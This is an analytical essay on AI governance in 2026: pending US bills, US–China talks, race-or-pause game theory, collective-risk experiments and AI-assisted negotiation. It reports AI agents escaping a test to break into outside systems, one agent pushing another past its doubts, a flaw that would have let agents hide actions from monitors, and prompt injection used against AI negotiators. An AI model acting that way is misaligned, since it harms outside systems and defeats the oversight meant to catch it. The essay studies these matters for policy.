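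Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would start in mid-2028, and several generations of leading models could arrive before then.

The November elections improved the bills' chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve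 American leadership.

Some new rules became binding that autumn, but they would not stop an American developer's agents from escaping a test. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

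### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different names for the talks, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" from the White House and "AI Dialogue" from the Chinese government.

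If AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, an early call through the incident channel might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the call wouldn't make another break-in less likely unless the two governments also agreed on how to test or contain such agents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

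Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

Neither account mentions a limit on training or a way to check that the other side is complying. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent adds that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, and that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the governments have agreed to talk about the dangers and have agreed on one use of AI that both should avoid, but they are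 still competing.

### Do incidents change more than forecasts?

The table shows what followed each kind of warning. Some of these events had several causes, so their placement is partly a matter of judgement.

| Kind of warning | Inside companies | In law and government | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by people | No leading developer paused after the 2023 letter | Biden's reporting order, later revoked, and state reporting laws | The 2023 summit |
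| Developers' statements about their models | Promises to admit outside evaluators | The voluntary accord | Possibly the US–China dialogue |
| Test results | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A June 2026 order for voluntary government testing | No clear example |
| Incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | A bill on emergency shutdowns, still in committee | The US–China incident channel |

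Incidents have clearly done more than forecasts to stop work inside companies. The comparison is a little unfair to forecasts, because the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause and the pauses of 2026 were much shorter. Companies also had more capable models by 2026 and might have taken the same letter more seriously then.

The evidence on law is more mixed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Two members of Congress introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. That speed suggests that much of the thinking, and perhaps the drafting, came earlier. Another frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft published in June, before the attack. The incident may have helped legislators win support for ideas they had already taken from forecasts.

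It is hard to tell whether the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies was a response to the summer's break-ins. Baker Botts discusses it as part of the pressure that grew after them, but Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Researchers who count only what happens after a famous incident will credit the incident with work that was already under way.

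### Could a small disaster teach the wrong lesson?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise against relying on a small AI disaster to frighten the world into preventing a large one. They think a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

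If a terrorist used an AI system to create a deadly virus, developers could treat the disaster as a reason to go faster. They could argue that the real danger is bad people with AI, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, developers could say that a smarter system would have seen through the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a clear warning will come at all. They say the public shrugged when AI systems lied, cheated and tried to escape in experiments. People could always find a reason not to worry, because the behaviour was rare or the setting was artificial. Slightly worse behaviour the next year would then seem like nothing new. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage may stay small until the danger is extreme.

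Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Governments mostly didn't ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, although even the disputed possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory might have persuaded them to. The United States did respond drastically to the September 11 attacks. It even overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were prepared to propose one.

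The events of 2026 count against their prediction of indifference. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", rather than blaming terrorists or careless customers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast.

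OpenAI also investigated the causes more closely than Yudkowsky and Soares expected a developer to. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the fatal Apollo 1 capsule fire to a probable wiring fault, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model without learning exactly what went wrong. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although that set made up only 22% of the test. Agents that had no acceptable way to give up were therefore much more likely to be involved, which suggests that developers should provide one. The company also found that cheating and forbidden communication had increased during training, but it could say only that the training may have contributed. These findings are useful but much less specific than NASA's, and another model got onto the internet in September.

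Other parts of the response look more like what Yudkowsky and Soares feared. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It has a good reason, since people can't keep up with hundreds of agents, but this means responding to dangerous AI partly by depending more on capable AI.

As written, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the break-in that inspired it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

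An unrelated scandal has also given politicians a reason to act on AI. Allegations of Chinese spying and illegal chip sales involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, dominated the hearings in early December and added momentum to export limits that lawmakers had already proposed. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations groundless. The scandal concerned who gets the chips, and a ban on sales to China wouldn't make an American model safer. The push for export limits is much closer to the Iraq example than to a considered response to the break-in.

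The elections are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about agents escaping human control and how many about their electricity bills.

### Warnings from AI systems themselves

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a company or government changing what it did because an AI system itself warned of a catastrophe or advised against a risky step. This is only weak evidence against the advice argument, because executives and ministers rarely publish what they ask AI systems, and a chief executive who dropped a plan on a chatbot's advice might not want to say so.

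The closest example from a developer is from OpenAI, which had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments as it prepared to restart its training in October. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them before training resumed. These were good warnings because engineers could check each flaw by reproducing it. But OpenAI had already decided to pause and had told the agents to look for flaws, so they didn't have to persuade a reluctant board.

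In another near case, last December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. The government hasn't said what the companies found, or how much of the work an AI system did. Human employees passed on the warning, and it concerned encryption rather than the AI's own behaviour.

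The warning was also unusually easy to heed. The NSA had already chosen the stronger standards and had been asking people to adopt them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies supported the change. Like the ozone negotiators, officials had a remedy that the industry could accept. Even so, the NSA could only urge many of the organisations at risk to upgrade, and some of the work will be slow and expensive.

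The July break-in produced a different kind of warning, in the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but a fellow agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. These passages were among the most relevant evidence available about what was coming, but nobody at OpenAI acted on them in time.

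OpenAI has since required automated monitors to examine the actions and available reasoning of models this capable whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof in the *Challenger* case, where managers demanded proof of danger before they would delay. But the rule works only if the agents' actions are visible to the monitors. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

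## Why might good advice fail when many parties must act together?

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause its own training in 2026. Slowing the whole field is harder, because a developer that stops alone may simply let a rival take the lead. Every developer could therefore believe the same good advice and still keep going.

### Race or pause

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to race towards a more powerful AI system or to pause. If both pause, each gains 4, in whatever units it cares about. If both race, each gains 5. A developer that races alone gains 10 and leaves its rival with nothing. But if anyone races, there is a probability $p$ of a disaster that costs each of them 100. On average, a developer gets:

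| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | $4$ | $-100p$ |
| Developer races | $10-100p$ | $5-100p$ |

If the rival races, the developer does 5 points better by racing too, however large $p$ is, because the disaster is just as likely either way. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when

$$10-100p>4,\quad\text{that is, } p<6\%.$$

And both developers do better by racing together than by pausing together only when

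$$5-100p>4,\quad\text{that is, } p<1\%.$$

Below 1%, both developers race and both gain from it, so they have nothing to coordinate. People outside the two firms might still want them to stop.

Between 1% and 6%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all cooperated. At 3%, for example, each developer gets 2 if both race and 4 if both pause, but one that breaks a joint pause gets 7. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives nuclear weapons as the classic case. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival, so both countries build them and each ends up 1 worse off.

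Above 6%, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to do so. At 10%, a developer would get 0 instead of 4 by breaking a joint pause, so it has no reason to break it. But if it expects its rival to race, it would rather race and lose 5 on average than pause and lose 10. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable.

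Now suppose both developers think the danger is 3%, and a trusted AI adviser convinces them that it is 10%. Neither would have kept a promise to pause before the advice, but now each would keep it if it trusted the other to do the same. If they distrust each other, they will still race, even though both believe the forecast.

Progress on safety can also leave developers worse off. Suppose both developers are pausing at 10%, and new safety work cuts the danger to 5%. They are back in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and each gets 0 instead of 4. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) warns of a similar "dangerous valley", in which a partial fix makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society to gain from the release. An AI adviser that finds a partial fix could therefore do harm, unless some rule stops developers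 from treating it as a complete one.

Developers that face the same choice repeatedly have another reason to cooperate. Suppose the danger is 3% each month, and each developer pauses until the other fails to, then never pauses again. A developer that cheats gets 3 extra points once, but 2 points fewer in every later month. It should therefore keep the deal if it expects more than one and a half further rounds, on average. Dasdan (2025) points out in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that such cooperation requires patient players, no final round, and actions that everyone can see, and doubts that AI development meets these conditions. If the first developer to succeed wins everything, there is no later round in which to punish it.

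All of these results depend on the payoffs as well as on $p$. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If that is right, and coming second is worth 6 instead of nothing, then pausing is best whatever the rival does when $p$ is above 6%, and the developers don't need to trust each other. A good forecast of what happens to the runner-up could therefore encourage restraint as much as a good forecast of disaster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with a different set of options and reaches a gloomier result. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other.

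### How much trust does a pause need?

In the assurance game, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Call that probability $q$. On average, pausing brings

$$4q-100p(1-q),$$

and racing brings

$$10q+5(1-q)-100p.$$

Pausing is better when

$$q>\frac{5}{100p-1}.$$

| Probability of disaster if anyone races | Confidence a developer needs that its rival will pause |
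|---|---|
| 6% | 100% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 10% |

So a more alarming forecast helps even when the developers are already in an assurance game. If the forecast gives racing a 10% chance of causing the disaster, a developer will pause only if it thinks its rival will probably pause too. At 50%, a one-in-ten chance that the rival will pause is enough. But even if racing were certain to cause the disaster, a developer would still race if it thought its rival was less than about 5% likely to pause, because it would expect to lose the 100 points anyway.

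### When the advisers disagree

Suppose the first developer's AI adviser puts the danger at 10% and the second's puts it at 3%. The second developer will race no matter what it expects the first to do. If the first developer knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks racing will leave both of them worse off. Its adviser's warning was accurate and honest, and the developer believed it, but the warning didn't change what the developer did.

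*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets a reassuring answer. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a developer will race if its adviser reports a risk below 6%. If five developers each consult a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of reporting a figure that low, the chance that at least one developer races is 41%. Developers also choose their own advisers, so a developer that wants to race can keep asking different AIs until one approves. A single adviser that everyone trusts would make it easier to agree on a pause,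 although several advisers that make independent mistakes are better for finding out the truth.

Developers may race even when their advisers agree. Suppose both advisers estimate the risk at 10%, but each reports only to its own client, and each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other was told 3%. A developer told 3% would race, so each is at most 50% confident that its rival will pause. That is less than the 56% it needs to pause too, and both race. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither knows that the other received the same warning.

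Telling each developer what the other heard may not be enough. Suppose the first developer learns that its rival also heard 10%, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is still unsure what the first developer heard. A rival that is unsure will race, for the reason just given. The first developer is therefore again at most 50% confident that its rival will hold back, so it races too. The same argument works if the doubt is one step further back.

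The developers need the forecast to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The usual way to achieve this is to announce the forecast to everyone at once, in public, so that each developer sees the others hear it. If ten boards each receive a confidential warning, they may all race, even if they might have paused after a public one. A public warning doesn't guarantee a pause, because racing is still the best response to a rival that races. Private doubts do less harm when the danger is greater. If the danger were 50%, a developer would pause unless it was at least 90% sure that its rival would race.

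### Can the danger be so great that it stops mattering?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a bigger disaster doesn't restrain developers once a race is under way. If one developer is going to race, the disaster threatens both whatever the other does, so the other's decision depends only on the prize (as in the right-hand column of the first table). Developers may therefore go ahead even when the expected result is bad for them. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

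Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. In the race-or-pause game, that threshold is the 6% line, where the expected loss from the disaster equals the 6 points a developer gains by breaking a joint pause. The two models differ mostly in timing, because Abraham and her colleagues have developers choose before the race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. An AI that gave the same warning two years earlier might therefore get a very different response.

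Tan's result also requires that the disaster be equally likely whether one developer races or both do. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own independent 10% risk. One racer then brings a 10% chance of disaster and two bring 19%. Against a racing rival, a developer loses 10 on average by pausing and

$$5-19=-14$$

by racing, so it should pause. It should also pause if its rival pauses, and the whole problem of trust disappears.

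Which assumption fits AI better depends on why systems fail. If both developers use the same training methods and would make the same mistake, the second developer adds little danger and Tan is right. If they might fail in different ways, or if a close race makes both careless, each developer makes everyone safer, including itself, by holding back. A board that has heard how dangerous the race is should therefore also ask its adviser how much of that danger would remain if the company stopped.

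### Experiments with a shared danger

Economists and psychologists have put people in small versions of this situation, usually to study climate negotiations. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

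When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. If every player paid the fair share of €20, each was certain to keep €20. Missing the target at 10% was sensible, because players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because there a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 per player. Most of the groups that failed at 90% missed the target narrowly.

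These players knew how much their group needed to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't. In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1 and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, both non-binding, and then made their real contributions.

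When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, a single player contributed far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when only the size of the loss was uncertain, with players knowing that it would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups contributed so little that they were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven groups were certain to lose because they contributed too little, and the other three had at least an 80% chance of losing.

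The collapse occurred because uncertainty about the threshold turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6. A player who contributes nothing while the others pay their shares saves €6 but loses €15, so contributing is the better choice as long as the others do. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer, though it is worth €2 to the whole group.

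Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed larger targets, 166 chips on average, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. They were mostly trying to get others to contribute. Conversation can still help people who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in another experiment did better when players could share their mood and expectations, although determined free riders ignored these messages.

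### How precise does a forecast have to be?

The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of $R$ chips, each extra chip reduces the expected loss to its buyer by $15/R$ euros. After the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs €0.95. Buying it is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{15}{R}\geq 0.95,\quad\text{that is, } R\leq 15.8.$$

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the line, using ten groups in each condition.

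| Where the threshold could be | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 condition, no group avoided the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably describe the same groups, and the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

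Developers need an AI adviser to tell them precisely where the danger begins, for example at what level of capability or after how much training. They don't need the same precision about the damage, such as whether a disaster would cost half the world's economy or all of it. If the adviser can only place the start of the danger somewhere between the next model and the tenth one after it, each developer has a reason to build one more model, since that particular model probably won't be the fatal one. Forecasters have repeatedly misjudged the speed of AI progress, so a narrow range may be hard to produce.

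Under the formula, the tolerable range also grows in proportion to the loss. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been tolerable. The loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone would be enormous compared with the cost of a pause, so developers who believed in the catastrophe might cooperate despite a very vague forecast. But neither study tested losses that large relative to the cost of avoiding them, and a developer that doubts there will be a catastrophe will count only a fraction of the loss.

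A precise forecast may also come late, after the parties have got used to distrusting each other. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a test of this in which 240 people played a version of Milinski's game. In three of the four conditions, the players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The researchers then counted how many groups had contributed at least $120, the average threshold.

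| What the players knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | 40% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | 70% |

The vague warning made little difference. The precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, eight of the ten groups gambled rather than contribute the full $132, or $22 a person, that would have guaranteed their safety.

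Students playing for a few dozen euros or dollars are poor stand-ins for AI companies. The students were equals, they made one kind of decision, and nobody could win the game by defecting. A developer that hopes to dominate its industry has a much stronger reason to defect than a student who hopes to save €6, so developers will probably cooperate less in the same circumstances. But developers can write contracts, inspect one another and ask governments for help, none of which the students could do.

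### When information makes a race more dangerous

Advisers can also tell developers about their rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which such information raises the risk of disaster. Each of $n$ teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

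First suppose that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, $\varepsilon$, raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. It also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

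up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity ($e=1$) and $\mu=2$, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams, each chooses $s=0.4$, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and his colleagues then worked out the risk when each team knows its own ability, and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
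|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity ($e=0.5$), $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, safety is highest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that learns its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. A team that learns it is far ahead can't be more than completely safe, so the gain in safety doesn't make up for the loss. With less enmity, though, open information can be safer than private information, as in the second row, because a team that knows only that its own ability is low will take risks even if its rival is no threat.

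The information in this model is about the teams' abilities. The teams already understand how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, so the result is a reason for caution about using AI analysts for purposes other than warning of danger, but not a reason to withhold warnings. If an AI accurately tells a company that its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the company may cancel a month of testing. A developer needs to know whether its rival has really paused, but everyone may be better off if the developer doesn't know how good the rival's unreleased model is.

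When abilities are public, the leading team is also safer the larger its lead. If a team that is behind openly drops out, the leader can therefore be more careful, which is another reason to think that one developer's restraint may achieve something.

### Is coordination needed at all?

All of this assumes that the parties need one another's cooperation. Greenblatt originally argued that they don't, at least for gradual disempowerment. Krueger responded with a model of two competing teams, A and B, each made up of humans and AIs. Humans are in charge of both at first, and each week the teams decide whether that should continue. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful then survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive and that its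 humans would no longer be in charge.

In this model, even if B's AI predicted the whole sequence correctly and gave excellent advice, B would still have to choose between giving up human control and losing to a team that had already given it up.

Greenblatt thought something like this was a reasonable model but objected to two of its assumptions. He asked why only one team could survive, and he wanted B's humans to ask for as much expected power *for themselves* as possible rather than for a guarantee. In his own version, Company A wants power only for AI systems descended from its own, and Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B's lead over A is random, ranging from three months ahead to three months behind.

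If developers have solved alignment, Greenblatt thinks B loses almost nothing. Its AI can compete exactly as A's does and still let the humans decide in the end how to use the winnings. B also has to keep its humans alive, but that takes a tiny fraction of its resources once AI is very powerful. So even if the winner takes everything, B wins nearly half the time, and self-interest is enough for it to leave the final decisions to humans without any agreement between the companies.

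If developers haven't solved alignment, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month's delay would give B a 50% chance of success. B then finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with an AI that its humans control is

$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6},$$

a third of what it was before.

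This example is a good argument for coordination. If both companies took the month, neither would lose its place, and whichever finished first would have a 50% chance of keeping humans in control. An agreement would therefore triple the chance that some humans stay in charge, from about 17% to 50%. Greenblatt accepted that coordination was possible in principle if the people at A also cared about keeping control, though he said it might not work. But he didn't count the example as gradual disempowerment. He thought the problem was that B failed to align its AI and the people at A didn't care.

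He denied only that coordination failures would leave *all* humans without power when their AIs were aligned. He found it at least somewhat plausible that poor coordination would lead to AI takeovers, human power grabs or the use of weapons of mass destruction, and "pretty plausible" that conflict would kill more than half of all people during a period of very fast AI progress.

### Paying for safety once or for ever

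Greenblatt identified one crux of his disagreement with Krueger. He thought a one-time sacrifice for alignment would let B make some progress, and suspected that Krueger expected the sacrifices never to end.

In a fast-growing economy, a permanent slowdown eventually leaves a company much further behind than a one-time delay. Suppose companies A and B start out equal and A doubles in size every month. If B loses one month to safety work and then grows as fast as A, it stays at half of A's size, and B's humans keep a third of everything the two companies own. If safety work instead makes B permanently slower, so that it doubles every 1.1 months, B falls to 22% of A's size after two years and about 2% after five, and its humans' share keeps shrinking toward zero.

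Krueger expected the cost to last because even an aligned AI is risky to trust until somebody has checked it thoroughly, and he thought good checks would remain extremely expensive. Every new system would need checking again, and people willing to say "seems aligned, let's ship" would win. Greenblatt hoped B could get its AIs to actively try to preserve human control and to align their own successors better. B would be relying partly on AIs that might not be trustworthy, but it would take that risk only once.

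Supporting people could be a lasting cost too. Greenblatt pointed out that feeding everyone takes only about 1% of the world's output. Another participant replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would take closer to 100%, and that a company that still employed people would lose to one that used only AI. Greenblatt answered that some humans would still be in control and could cheaply support the rest, though he didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. The participant then asked whether a country that supported its citizens would lose to one that cared only about power. In an economy ten times as large, today's standard of living would take only 10% of output each year, but that is still a serious handicap against a rival that spends nothing on its citizens.

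Developers could help settle the dispute by recording how much time and computing the safety work on each new model takes. Amounts that shrink with every generation would support Greenblatt, and amounts that stay level would support Krueger. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the break-in has so far taken time and computing on a recurring basis.

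## Could AI help societies coordinate?

Even if all developers want a pause, they may fail to agree on one because they disagree about the danger, can't work out terms in time, or suspect that others would cheat. Several proposals would use AI to remove one of these obstacles. These proposals help most when every party would already prefer a deal it could trust, because none of them makes winning a race less valuable.

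### Agreeing on the danger

In the race-or-pause game, two developers kept racing because one's adviser put the risk at 10% and the other's at 3%. A shared forecast would remove that disagreement. Forethought suggested in 2025 that AI systems with strong track records could help rivals agree on what to expect, if both sides trusted the systems enough. Forethought has also sketched a tool that anyone could query like a search engine to get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's.

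Two hostile governments could start by asking one AI system the same few hundred questions about the coming year and checking the answers together. A good score would make its next short-range forecast hard to dismiss. It would be much weaker support for a forecast about a kind of disaster that has never happened, and an agreement to pause AI development would depend on a forecast of that kind.

### Finding a deal

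Even friendly governments struggle with the volume of material in international negotiations. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that delegates to climate talks can face more than 120 agenda items in a few days and over 100,000 pages of reading. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn to set priorities and look for common ground. They were allies preparing for talks, which is much easier than bargaining with an enemy.

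Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a more ambitious system. Each party tells its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which receives private information from both sides, keeps it confidential, and searches for deals that both would like. Suppose one country cares mainly about importing chips and the other about inspections. If both hide this to look tough, their diplomats may compromise halfway on each issue. A mediator with both countries' real priorities could propose free imports in exchange for full inspections, which both would prefer.

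However, the parties may lie to the mediator too. Suppose a pause by country B would be worth between $0 and $100 billion to country A, and would cost B an amount in the same range. Every value is equally likely, and each country knows only its own figure. A payment from A to B could make both better off in half of all cases. But A gains by understating what it would pay, and B gains by overstating its costs. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics implies that no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal here without an outside subsidy. The best unsubsidized arrangement produces a deal only when the pause is worth at least $25 billion more to A than it costs B, which happens in 28% of cases.

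The countries still get 84% of the total possible gain, because the lost deals are the least valuable ones. Commenters on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* suggested that reputation, repeated dealings and a wider range of issues to trade might reduce the loss further, though none could cite a proof.

### How good are AI negotiators?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in the deals they made, while dominant agents claimed more.

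Prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the other side's AI obeys them, was also an effective tactic. A delegate that an opponent could trick into revealing its government's lowest acceptable offer would be worse than no delegate. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now badly outdated model, so the tournament is weak evidence of how easily today's best systems could be tricked this way.

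*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that telling AI negotiators what the other side wanted didn't reliably get them better deals, even though they understood the information and referred to it early in their reasoning. They often gave the other side something it valued without getting something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Making the agents state what they wanted for each concession made single moves look shrewder but didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

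AI systems are also still poor advisers on real conflicts, according to *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT). IFIT gave six leading chatbots scenarios from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Their average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. The best, ChatGPT, scored 47, just below the pass mark of 50. At that rate of improvement, some will probably pass next year, though IFIT sets both the questions and the pass mark.

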